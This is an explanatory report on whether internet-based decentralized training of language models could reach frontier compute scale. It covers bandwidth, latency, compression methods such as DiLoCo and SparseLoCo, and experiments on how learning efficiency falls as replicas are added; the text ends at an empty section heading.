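# Whether Decentralized AI Training Could Reach Frontier Scale

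## What a frontier training run needs, and what “decentralized” means

Decentralized AI training means training one AI model on machines that many independent parties own and that only the internet connects. The usual method is close to the opposite: a single company gathers tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in one place, or in a few, and trains its model there. Startups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have nevertheless trained language models over the internet, some with tens of billions of parameters. Supporters hope that such networks could one day match the computing power behind the largest models and so loosen the hold of a few firms on AI. For regulators the same prospect is a problem. As Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out, many proposals for monitoring AI assume that large training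 runs happen in big data centers, which a government can find. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, and much of the public data on the subject comes from it.)

Whether either side is right depends mostly on how much computation a training run takes, how much data the machines have to exchange, how much hardware people would contribute, and at what price.

### How training works

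A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives a probability for every possible next token. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves the parameters in small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and measures how far the predictions missed the actual next tokens. It then works backwards through the model to calculate which way and how strongly a small change to each parameter would affect the error (the backward pass). The result is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. An update rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to make a small change to all the parameters, and the next step starts from the changed model.

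The steps have to happen in order, because step 1,001 starts from the parameters that step 1,000 produced. Many chips can share the work within a step by processing different parts of the batch, but they must combine their results before the next step begins. A bigger batch lets more chips share the work, but past the critical batch size, extra text in each step brings diminishing returns, as Epoch AI explained in a 2024 analysis of the limits to scaling. So a training run can't be divided like a search through a billion independent cases, where a million strangers could each take a thousand and report back at the end.

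The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple rule gives the total for a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes twice as many, which adds four. The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation needed for long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count.

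INTELLECT-1, a small model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but no training run reaches that speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into training arithmetic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B provides a realistic value. By Epoch AI's figures, it took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, which is 40 percent utilization. At that rate, a single H100 would need almost five years to train INTELLECT-1 and more than 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

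### What travels between the machines

There are two main ways to divide a model's training among machines, and they load the network very differently.

In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works on its own share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients over the network, so that all replicas make the same change and stay identical. The size of the gradient depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text a machine has just processed. For a model of 10 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, each machine has to send about 40 gigabytes and receive about as much at every step. This is routine inside a data center but not between sites. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), puts long-distance links at 10 to 100 times slower than the links inside a cluster.

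Data parallelism also sets a minimum amount of memory for each machine. The parameters of that model take up 20 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the gradient and optimizer state need several times more. A good home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory cannot hold all of this.

Pipeline parallelism avoids this by splitting the model across machines. A model consists of dozens of layers that process each token in turn, and each machine holds only some of them. The first machine runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers, and so on to the end. Gradients for those activations then travel back along the same chain. The traffic depends on the number of tokens and on the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. With a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, each token adds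 about 8 kilobytes of traffic across each boundary in each direction, so a million tokens add about 8 gigabytes.

That is a lot of traffic, but it grows more slowly than the computation. Doubling the width doubles the traffic per token and quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time on communication. Ryabinin and colleagues described this relation as a square-cube law in their 2023 paper on SWARM, a method for pipeline training on unreliable machines. However, a machine that lags or drops out holds up the rest of its chain unless another machine has the same layers. Every hop also adds delay, which Dong and colleagues report can reach 200 milliseconds between the United States and Australia. Large runs often combine the two methods by running several pipelines in parallel, each serving as one replica.

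Reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use to refine a model after the main phase of training (pretraining), puts much less strain on the network. The model writes many attempted solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the machines only have to write attempts, and they can do that with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so updates can be exchanged in the background. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes (a node is one participant's machine or server) this way, and its network for writing attempts used four times the compute of the nodes that did the training, according to Epoch AI. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it skipped pretraining, which is the phase where synchronization is hard and the one the formula above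 measures.

### Three arrangements under one word

"Decentralized" is now used for arrangements that have little in common except that the machines are far apart. Epoch AI, for example, has used the word both for volunteers on home internet connections and for Microsoft and Google linking their own giant data centers.

| Arrangement | Hardware and its owners | Links and their owners |
|---|---|---|
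| Volunteer swarm | Individuals' own machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, which join and leave at will | Household internet connections, from whichever provider each volunteer pays |
| Pooled clusters | A small number of data-center servers that different parties own or rent | The hosting data centers' commercial internet connections; no participant controls the route |
| Single-owner multi-site training | Several data centers that one company runs | Dedicated fiber that the company owns or leases |

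A single node in a pooled cluster may be a server with eight H100s in a professional facility. Pooled clusters can still be mistaken for volunteer swarms because their traffic runs over the public internet and a run may be permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can take part without an organizer's approval. Covenant-72B, the large run that Covenant AI organized, used a pooled cluster, so its success is weak evidence about what gaming computers could do. Dong and colleagues separate “organizational” decentralization, where one organization coordinates its own data centers, from the “community-driven” kind, which includes both home devices and rented cloud servers. Dividing runs by who controls the hardware is right for questions of power, but it puts pooled clusters and volunteer swarms in the same category despite a large difference in bandwidth and memory.

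Unlike the other kinds of decentralized training, single-owner training spreads a run across several locations without spreading control over it. Epoch AI judges that Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. This appeals to such a company because several sites can draw electricity from several regional power supplies. The “owner” is the company that decides what all the machines do, even if it rents them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies; the data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, for instance, belongs to Amazon and serves Anthropic. A successful run of this kind is evidence that distance is no great obstacle over good fiber, but not that thousands of strangers would supply the chips.

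### Where the frontier stands

A frontier run is a training run that uses about as much compute as the largest of its time. The largest with a published compute estimate is Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate dates from September 2025, and Epoch AI's overview of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Grok 4 used about 8,000 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and about a thousand times as much as the biggest decentralized pretraining runs up to the end of 2025.

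Grok 4 has very likely lost the record since then, but nobody outside the companies can say to which model. The leading developers of closed models have not published the training compute of their 2026 models, and Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models from any time after early 2025. When a developer discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI sometimes infers a plausible amount of compute from benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a rough count, but a high score can come from a better method as well as a bigger run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, informally estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and three months of training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. These assumptions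 are guesses about what the companies had available rather than observations of how they used it.

Data centers are harder to hide, and Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images and permits. It expresses size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. In its database, as updated on 23 November 2026, the largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts for computing hardware and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, follows with 1.02 million, and New Carlisle with 0.82 million. In August 2024 the largest site had 80,000. The order can change within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 on power on 6 November. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

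If all of Colossus 2 ran one training job at Llama's speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, it would match Grok 4's training compute in about ten days and reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred. But a site is rarely used for just one run, and Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2. Even so, a frontier between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP looks plausible for late 2026, and 5 × 10²⁶ is better treated as a minimum.

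### What “reaching the frontier” could mean

Because the frontier moves this fast, a claim that decentralized training could reach it means little without a date. The easiest target is a past model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 4 percent of the compute used for Grok 4. Chips become faster and cheaper, so a fixed target gets easier to reach every year, even for a network whose budget never grows. Reaching GPT-4's scale would be an achievement and might matter for some risks, but it would not make the network a competitor of the leading companies.

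Matching the frontier as it advances is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a network has to grow that fast just to stay equally far behind. A network that grew tenfold a year would halve the gap each year and would need ten years to close a thousandfold gap.

A network could also aim to match the frontier's capability rather than its compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor and still got better results on useful tasks such as coding and search. Better methods would also help a decentralized network if its developers learned of them. The network could also start from somebody else's model, as INTELLECT-2 did, but most of the capability would then come from a centralized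 run. Without such a shortcut, compute is a fair guide to capability. INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI notes that this is close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with similar training compute and less than a sixth of the parameters.

### The limits

Communication is the most obvious limit on decentralized training. If the nodes spend most of their time waiting for one another's data, utilization collapses. The standard remedy is to let the replicas train independently for a number of steps, called the synchronization interval, before they exchange updates. But the replicas diverge during that interval, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of work. Learning efficiency measures this effect. It is the compute that a centralized run would need to produce an equally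 good model, divided by the compute that the network actually used. At a learning efficiency of one half, a network must do twice as much arithmetic as a centralized run for the same result.

So compensating for slow links can require more chips, whose supply is also limited. The chips do exist, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of the rest is already in use, so a network would have to persuade or pay its owners to contribute it.

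The fair way to compare costs is by the price of a useful FLOP, meaning one that still counts after deductions for idle time and lost learning efficiency. A graphics card that is cheap by the hour can be expensive by this measure. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet at all, because they can afford to build more efficient data centers. That would leave the method to firms with smaller budgets.

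Networks of strangers have two other problems. The machines differ in speed and drop out without notice, and some participants may submit false results to collect a reward or sabotage the model. Epoch AI considers both problems important but expects neither to prevent training at scale. Solving them still takes some hardware away from training, because the network needs spare nodes to replace those that leave and must also check results.

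## A 671-billion-parameter model over home internet connections

On paper, communication looks like the most severe limit on decentralized training. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If home computers trained it by ordinary data parallelism, over connections that upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps), exchanging gradients alone would take about 5,000 years. Known techniques reduce that to about a year, but the largest model anyone has trained with them over the internet is only one-ninth the size.

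### Where the 5,000 years come from

DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per batch, that makes about 235,000 training steps, and ordinary data parallelism needs an exchange at every one of them. At 32 bits per number, the gradient fills 2.7 terabytes. Each machine has to move that amount twice:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 days

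235,000 exchanges × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years

Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000 years. It explains the factor of two as one upload plus one download. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive the same factor for machines that average their gradients among themselves. Each machine has to send almost two numbers per parameter and receive as many, first partial sums and then finished ones. The upload alone therefore takes the full eight days, even though a home connection can upload and download at once and usually downloads faster.

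Adding machines would not shorten the exchange, because each machine has to move a full gradient however many there are. Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay on the Pluralis Research website, that idle machines hardly matter as long as the network as a whole gets through enough work. This is true when the machines can work independently. But if replicas have to wait eight days between steps, a million of them take as long per step as ten, and past the critical batch size the extra text they process adds little.

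The example also overstates the difficulty in one respect, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Only some of its parameters are used for each token, but the gradient for all of them has to be sent. However, the example assumes that a home computer could hold the model, which understates the difficulty. By the same formula, the largest model that could complete an exchange in ten minutes at 60 Mbps has about 600 million parameters.

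### Sending less

The simplest saving comes from synchronizing less often. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each replica sends the total change in its parameters since the last synchronization (its update) instead of a gradient for every step. Epoch AI reports that the method could synchronize every 500 steps with only a small loss in performance, although the loss grows with the number of replicas. Synchronizing every 30 steps cuts the 5,300 years to 178, and synchronizing every 500 cuts them to 11.

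Replicas can also send each value with fewer bits. Prime Intellect used 8 bits instead of 32 for INTELLECT-1, and Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, used 4. Researchers have experimented with a single bit but have not yet shown that this works at scale.

The third method is to send only the largest values. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI's run did this with an optimizer called SparseLoCo. Each replica divides its update into blocks of 4,096 values and picks the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds a 12-bit address for its position in the block. A block then takes up 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The replica keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to its next update, so small but persistent changes build up until they are large enough to be sent.

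Most of the remaining data is addresses, so rounding the values further would save very little. A perfect code would need only about 7.4 bits per address, which I calculate would give a 219-fold reduction once the 2-bit value is added. But Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit required too much extra processing.

| What each exchange contains | Size | Every step | Every 30 steps | Every 500 steps |
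|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values at 32 bits | 2,700 GB | 5,300 years | 178 years | 11 years |
| All values at 8 bits | 670 GB | 1,330 years | 44 years | 2.7 years |
| All values at 4 bits | 340 GB | 670 years | 22 years | 1.3 years |
| The largest 1 in 64, at 2 bits plus address | 18 GB | 36 years | 1.2 years | 27 days |

The times in the table cover only data transfer, assuming a speed of 60 Mbps and including the factor of two from above. With Covenant AI's settings, an interval of 30 steps and 146-fold compression, training would require about 7,800 exchanges of 82 minutes each, or 1.2 years in total.

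That figure is probably too low for a sizable network, because SparseLoCo has every replica download the compressed updates of all the others instead of an average. With 20 replicas, each would have to download about 350 gigabytes per exchange, which takes two and a half hours at the median US home download speed and adds up to 2.2 years. With 1,000 replicas, the downloads would take more than a century. A central server could add up the updates and send out a single sum, but replicas pick different positions to update, so the sum of many sparse updates would have values at nearly every position. At 4 bits per value, it would be about as large as the downloads for 20 replicas. The download size would then stop growing with the number of replicas, but the values would have to be rounded again, which Covenant AI's run did not test.

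Overlapping transfer with computing saves time without reducing the amount of data sent. In Streaming DiLoCo, the replicas exchange one part of the model at a time while they continue training, so a run takes as long as the computing or the transfer, whichever is longer. Overlap could hide 100 days of transfer in a 100-day run, but the 1.2 years of transfer needed here is more than four times that.

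Overlapping communication with computation also helps less as runs grow. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 7, so overlap could have hidden about five times as much traffic. But a model twice as large needs about twice as many tokens, so it takes four times the compute, and four times the hardware to finish in the same time. Each computing interval then gets shorter while each exchange gets longer. Epoch AI calculates that the exchange would take as long as the computation once the model is 2.7 times as large.

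How far researchers have combined these methods depends on the size of the model:

- At 512 million parameters, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) compares several degrees of sparsity with 8 replicas and an interval of 15.
- At 8 billion, SparseLoCo ran with 15 participants and an interval of 30.
- At 10 billion, INTELLECT-1 combined an interval of 100 with 8-bit values, which reduces traffic 400-fold.
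- At 20 billion, a method called CocktailSGD combined rounding with sparsity, but only to fine-tune existing models.
- At 72 billion, Covenant-72B combined an interval of 30 with 146-fold compression, a reduction of about 4,400-fold. Its participants stopped training during each exchange, so it did not use overlap.

None of these runs came near the 27 days in the table's last cell. Epoch AI, which is optimistic about bandwidth, concedes that many of the techniques have not been tested at scale or in combination. Reported speeds also warrant some caution, since Lidin and colleagues give 70 seconds for an exchange whose upload alone should take about 143 seconds at their stated limit of 110 Mbps.

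### Are connections keeping up with chips?

The median US home upload speed roughly tripled in four years, to 68.31 Mbps in the first quarter of 2026, while the median download speed rose 76 percent, to 316.34 Mbps. The figures come from the speed-test company Ookla, as reported in *Ookla*, a blog post from IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list the speeds of three generations of Nvidia data center servers, built around the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022).

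| | Period | Growth | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US median home upload | 2022–2026 | 3× | 32% |
| US median home download | 2022–2026 | 1.8× | 15% |
| Arithmetic speed of an Nvidia server | 2017–2022 | 7.9× | 51% |
| Network links between those servers | 2017–2022 | 8× | 52% |
| Memory bandwidth in those servers | 2017–2022 | 3.7× | 30% |

On these figures, the gap between home connections and chips is widening by about 15 percent a year for uploads and faster for downloads. These rates are rough because the figures cover different periods. Inside data centers, the ratio of link speed to arithmetic speed shows no steady trend. From the V100 to the A100, links (mostly InfiniBand) became four times as fast, while arithmetic at 16 bits per number became 2.5 times as fast. From the A100 to the H100, links became twice as fast and arithmetic 3.2 times as fast, so the ratio hardly changed over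 the two generations. An H100 server's links carry 3,200 gigabits per second, about 47,000 times the median US home upload speed.

Home uploads may not keep growing at 32 percent a year, because much of the gain came from cable companies reassigning part of their frequency range to uploads. In TelecomLead's *U.S. Municipal Broadband Networks Deliver Faster Upload Speeds and Strong Fiber Performance*, upload speeds at the cable provider Xfinity rose from 44.98 to 79.83 Mbps between December 2024 and December 2025. There is no guarantee of many more such jumps. A household's type of connection matters more than the trend. The municipal network Pulse Fiber already reached 314.46 Mbps in the same comparison, and at that speed the transfer would take 85 days instead of 1.2 years. At the worldwide average of 19.9 Mbps that ISPreview reported in 2026, from a different speed test, it would take 3.7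 years.

Business lines and leased fiber have no typical speed, because customers choose how much capacity to buy. Bandwidth for pooled clusters and single-owner training is therefore largely a question of budget. Participants also may not need much. Lidin and colleagues assumed 110 Mbps of upload for servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, about a third of what a household on Pulse Fiber gets.

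### Latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the time a signal takes to arrive. Money and engineering can increase bandwidth almost without limit, but the speed of light limits how far latency can fall. Light in glass fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal to the opposite side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometers away, takes at least a tenth of a second, and longer in practice because cables don't follow the shortest route.

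This delay hardly matters for replicas. If the DeepSeek-sized run lost 0.2 seconds at each of its 235,000 steps, it would lose 13 hours in total, or under half an hour if the replicas exchanged updates only every 30 steps. Irregular delays are more of a nuisance. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that long-distance connections can hold up a message by several seconds, and cites earlier findings that large models lose accuracy quickly when updates arrive more than a few steps late. But replicas that compute for 20 minutes between exchanges can wait a few seconds for the slowest one.

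Network delays slow pipelines more, because every step involves a trip along the whole chain and back. Suppose 16 machines form a chain with a tenth of a second between neighbors. The text takes 1.5 seconds to travel forward, and the gradients take another 1.5 seconds to return. A run that must finish 235,000 steps in 100 days has 37 seconds for each step, so the chain loses about 8 percent of its time. With 80 machines, one for each layer of Covenant-72B, it would lose 16 seconds per step, or more than 40 percent. The usual remedy is to cut the batch into small pieces and send them one after another, so that each machine works on one piece while the next is on its way. This keeps the chain busy in the middle of a step, but some machines still sit idle while it fills at the start and empties at the end.

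Firewalls can also be an obstacle. Luo and colleagues first planned to spread a pipeline across several universities but dropped the idea because campus firewalls block direct connections between machines. They switched to replicas that report to a central server at set intervals, such as every ten minutes, and tested this on models of up to about a billion parameters.

### The square-cube law

Pipelines benefit from the square-cube law, under which larger models do more arithmetic for every byte they send. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) derives the law from a simplified pipeline in which each machine multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the machine passes on only n² numbers, so the arithmetic per byte grows in proportion to n. In a language model, n corresponds roughly to the width.

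Covenant-72B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and about 0.9 billion parameters per layer. A machine holding one layer in the middle of a chain would have to send about 33 kilobytes per token, half forward and half back. A 60 Mbps upload could carry 229 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter for each token, the machine would perform about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 0.3 percent of what an H100 achieves in practice. Doubling the model's width would raise this to 0.6 percent, so the law helps, but a home connection would still leave a fast chip mostly idle.

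Putting more layers on each machine helps proportionally, up to the limit of its memory. Compression helps more. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research has found a way to shrink the traffic between layers up to a hundredfold, which would bring the H100 in this example to about 30 percent of its practical speed. Slower chips also need less bandwidth to stay busy. Ryabinin and colleagues used T4s, low-power Nvidia chips, and 8-bit compression to train a model with about a billion parameters at under 200 Mbps.

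Under the square-cube law, widening a model's layers increases computation faster than communication. Adding layers on extra machines leaves the traffic per machine unchanged and increases latency by lengthening the pipeline. This counts against Long's suggestion that pipelines could already train models with trillions of parameters if developers simply made the models very deep.

Replicas don't benefit from the law at all, because doubling a model's parameters doubles both the arithmetic per token and the size of the update each replica sends. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines replication with pipelining by applying SparseLoCo to replicas that are themselves pipelines, so each machine exchanges compressed updates only for the layers it holds.

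### The limit inside data centers

Moving data becomes a problem even for a company with the best links available. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarizes the work of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, puts the limit for a three-month run at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP; their paper gives about 10²⁸. Beyond that limit, chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data.

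A larger run with the same deadline needs more chips, but the batch can't grow as fast as the number of chips without wasting text. Each chip therefore gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Halving the sides of a piece cuts its arithmetic to an eighth but its data only to a quarter, so below a certain size, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. This limits how large a run can get before data movement slows it down. The limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because arithmetic sped up more between the two chips than links and memory did.

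If a company accepted poor utilization and kept adding chips, it would reach what Epoch AI calls the latency wall at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, where training steps would have to be too short for signals to pass between chips in time. The calculation assumes a delay of 9 millionths of a second and tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across chips and requires the chips to communicate after nearly every multiplication. With a delay of a tenth of a second and everything else unchanged, the wall would be at roughly 35 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP by the same formula, which is why tensor parallelism stays inside data centers.

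The limit of 2 × 10²⁸, which dates from November 2024, is a rough estimate because it depends on the square of several uncertain quantities. Epoch AI's article mentions a newer finding by Zhang and colleagues that batches can grow faster with the size of the run, which would raise the limit to about 3 × 10³⁰. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimate that faster links between servers, already on sale at the time, would allow about 10³⁰.

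The lower figure would start to matter within one to two years, since the frontier is plausibly between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 and growing about fivefold a year. It assumes that all chips combine their results at every step, so it would not apply in the same way to a network of replicas that exchange results infrequently. Companies may therefore come to want infrequent exchange inside their own data centers as well, if it doesn't reduce learning efficiency too much.

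## The DiLoCo scaling experiments: what is lost when copies of a model train apart

Exchanging updates only every 30 or 100 steps greatly reduces the bandwidth needed, but the resulting model is usually a little worse than one trained on the same text with ordinary data parallelism. The difference is tiny with two or four replicas. With dozens it can be severe, although newer optimizers have greatly reduced it. Experiments have used up to 128 replicas, while a volunteer swarm might need thousands.

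### Why replicas drift

All replicas begin a round with the same parameters but train on different text, so they differ slightly after the first step. From the second step on, each replica computes gradients for its own parameters, and the replicas move further apart until the next exchange. This divergence is called replica drift. When the network averages the updates, changes that the replicas share survive, but conflicting changes partly cancel, even though the chips used computation to produce them.

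*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) compares DiLoCo with model merging, where developers fine-tune several copies of a model for different tasks and then add up the changes. The merged model often does worse on each task than the copy specialized for it because the changes interfere with each other. This interference grows with more copies and longer separate training. DiLoCo similarly does worse with more replicas and longer intervals between synchronizations.

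Drift is only part of the explanation. In DiLoCo's inner steps, each replica updates its own copy of the model, usually with an optimizer called AdamW. After a set number of inner steps, an outer step averages the replicas' total changes, adds momentum (a share of the direction from earlier rounds) and applies the result to the shared model. AdamW rescales the gradient for each parameter by the typical size of its recent gradients, so large and small gradients lead to changes of similar size. Ordinary training averages gradients before rescaling them, whereas DiLoCo averages only after each replica has rescaled its own.

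Averaging gradients before the optimizer processes them can give a different update than averaging afterwards. Suppose an extreme optimizer keeps only the sign of each gradient, and three replicas have gradients of +3, −1 and −1 for some parameter. Their average is +1/3, so the sign is positive. If each replica takes the sign first, the values are +1, −1 and −1, which average to −1/3, and the parameter moves in the opposite direction.

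Noise makes such reversals more common. Replicas normally split a batch of fixed size, so each of 64 replicas trains on a sixty-fourth of the text at every step. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simplified DiLoCo, finds that several replicas produce more noise than one at the same total batch size.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, tested how much of the penalty remains without drift. They trained a model with 178 million parameters and averaged the replicas after every step. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss was 3.157, compared with 2.880 for ordinary training. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, so lower is better.) With an exchange every 30 steps, the loss was 3.208, only slightly worse. Only the 30-step runs used momentum in the outer step,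 so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a network with faster links would gain little by averaging its replicas more often, unless it returned to averaging gradients.

### What Charles and colleagues measured

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of DiLoCo with few replicas. The Google team trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight replicas, with an exchange every 30 steps, and tuned the settings for each combination of model size and replica count. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. Models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher loss means that the model learned less from the same compute.

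| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

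The penalty rises with the number of replicas and falls with the size of the model. A single replica does better than ordinary training, because momentum in the outer step helps even when there is nothing to average. Comparing several replicas with ordinary training therefore understates the penalty from adding replicas. At 10 billion parameters, four replicas were 0.3 percent worse than ordinary training but 0.5 percent worse than one replica.

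It is less certain how far the penalty would keep shrinking. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve of loss against model size for each number of replicas. Extending those curves puts four replicas ahead of ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters and eight replicas ahead at roughly 10 billion. But the four-replica model they actually trained at 10 billion parameters was still behind, by at least as much as at 2.4 billion. Better tuning might have closed the gap.

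Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps between synchronizations and found that the loss rose with the interval, but less so for larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size. An interval of 1,000 steps did little harm at 160 million parameters but noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The 160-million and 600-million models were trained on different datasets, so size may not be the only reason. Still, anyone planning a network that relies on intervals of 500 steps to save bandwidth can't assume that a very large model will train well with them.

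The number of replicas appears to matter more than the interval. In the experiments of Horoi and colleagues, a model with 178 million parameters had a loss of 2.950 with 8 replicas and an interval of 30. Making the interval eight times longer raised the loss by 2 percent, while using eight times as many replicas raised it by 8 percent.

### From 8 replicas to 10,000

A loss increase of 1 percent sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0953. Since compute grows with the square of the parameters, making up for a 1 percent higher loss takes

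1.01^(2 ÷ 0.0953) ≈ 1.23

times the compute.

Epoch AI reads the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that a move from one replica to eight costs as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute. It then supposes that every further eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5:

10,000 = 8^4.43

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

By this estimate, a network of 10,000 replicas would have a learning efficiency of about one-sixth. Since frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, this would set the network back by a little over a year. Epoch AI calls the loss of efficiency “not trivial” but notes that longer training or more hardware could make up for it.

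The result depends heavily on the starting value. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight replicas gave a loss 1.1 percent higher than ordinary training, which corresponds to 1.25 times the compute rather than 1.5. Starting from 1.25, the same extrapolation gives a factor of 2.7 for 10,000 replicas. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their model sizes and replica counts, which gives 1.6 for eight replicas and almost 9 for 10,000. But that formula assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, which their own measurements contradict. They tried three other formulas and did not settle which is right. The one that best predicted held-out results has the number of replicas in an exponent, so with enough replicas it would imply that larger models learn worse than smaller ones.

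A bigger problem is the assumption that each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by the same percentage. At 2.4 billion parameters, the first doubling raised the loss by 0.3 percent, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.8. Horoi and colleagues continued to 128 replicas with their 178-million-parameter model, and the increase grew from 0.5 percent for the first doubling to 5 percent for the last. At 128 replicas, each replica processed only 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text.

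They also trained a model with 512 million parameters on 64 replicas, and its loss was 8.7 percent higher than with ordinary training. By the conversion above, that corresponds to almost six times the compute. The extrapolation predicts a factor of 2.25 for 64 replicas and reaches six only at 10,000 replicas. The conversion is rough because it comes from models that Charles and colleagues trained on other text, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

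These models are tiny, though, and the penalty again shrank with size. With 64 replicas, it fell from 10.9 percent at 178 million parameters to 8.7 percent at 512 million. Larger models also train on larger batches. If 10,000 replicas shared DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get 6,300 tokens, more than in the 128-replica experiment. Nobody has shown that the penalty would then be tolerable. For standard DiLoCo, the sixfold figure is best treated as an illustration of how penalties compound, and it may be too low, judging by the experiments with many replicas.

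### Better optimizers

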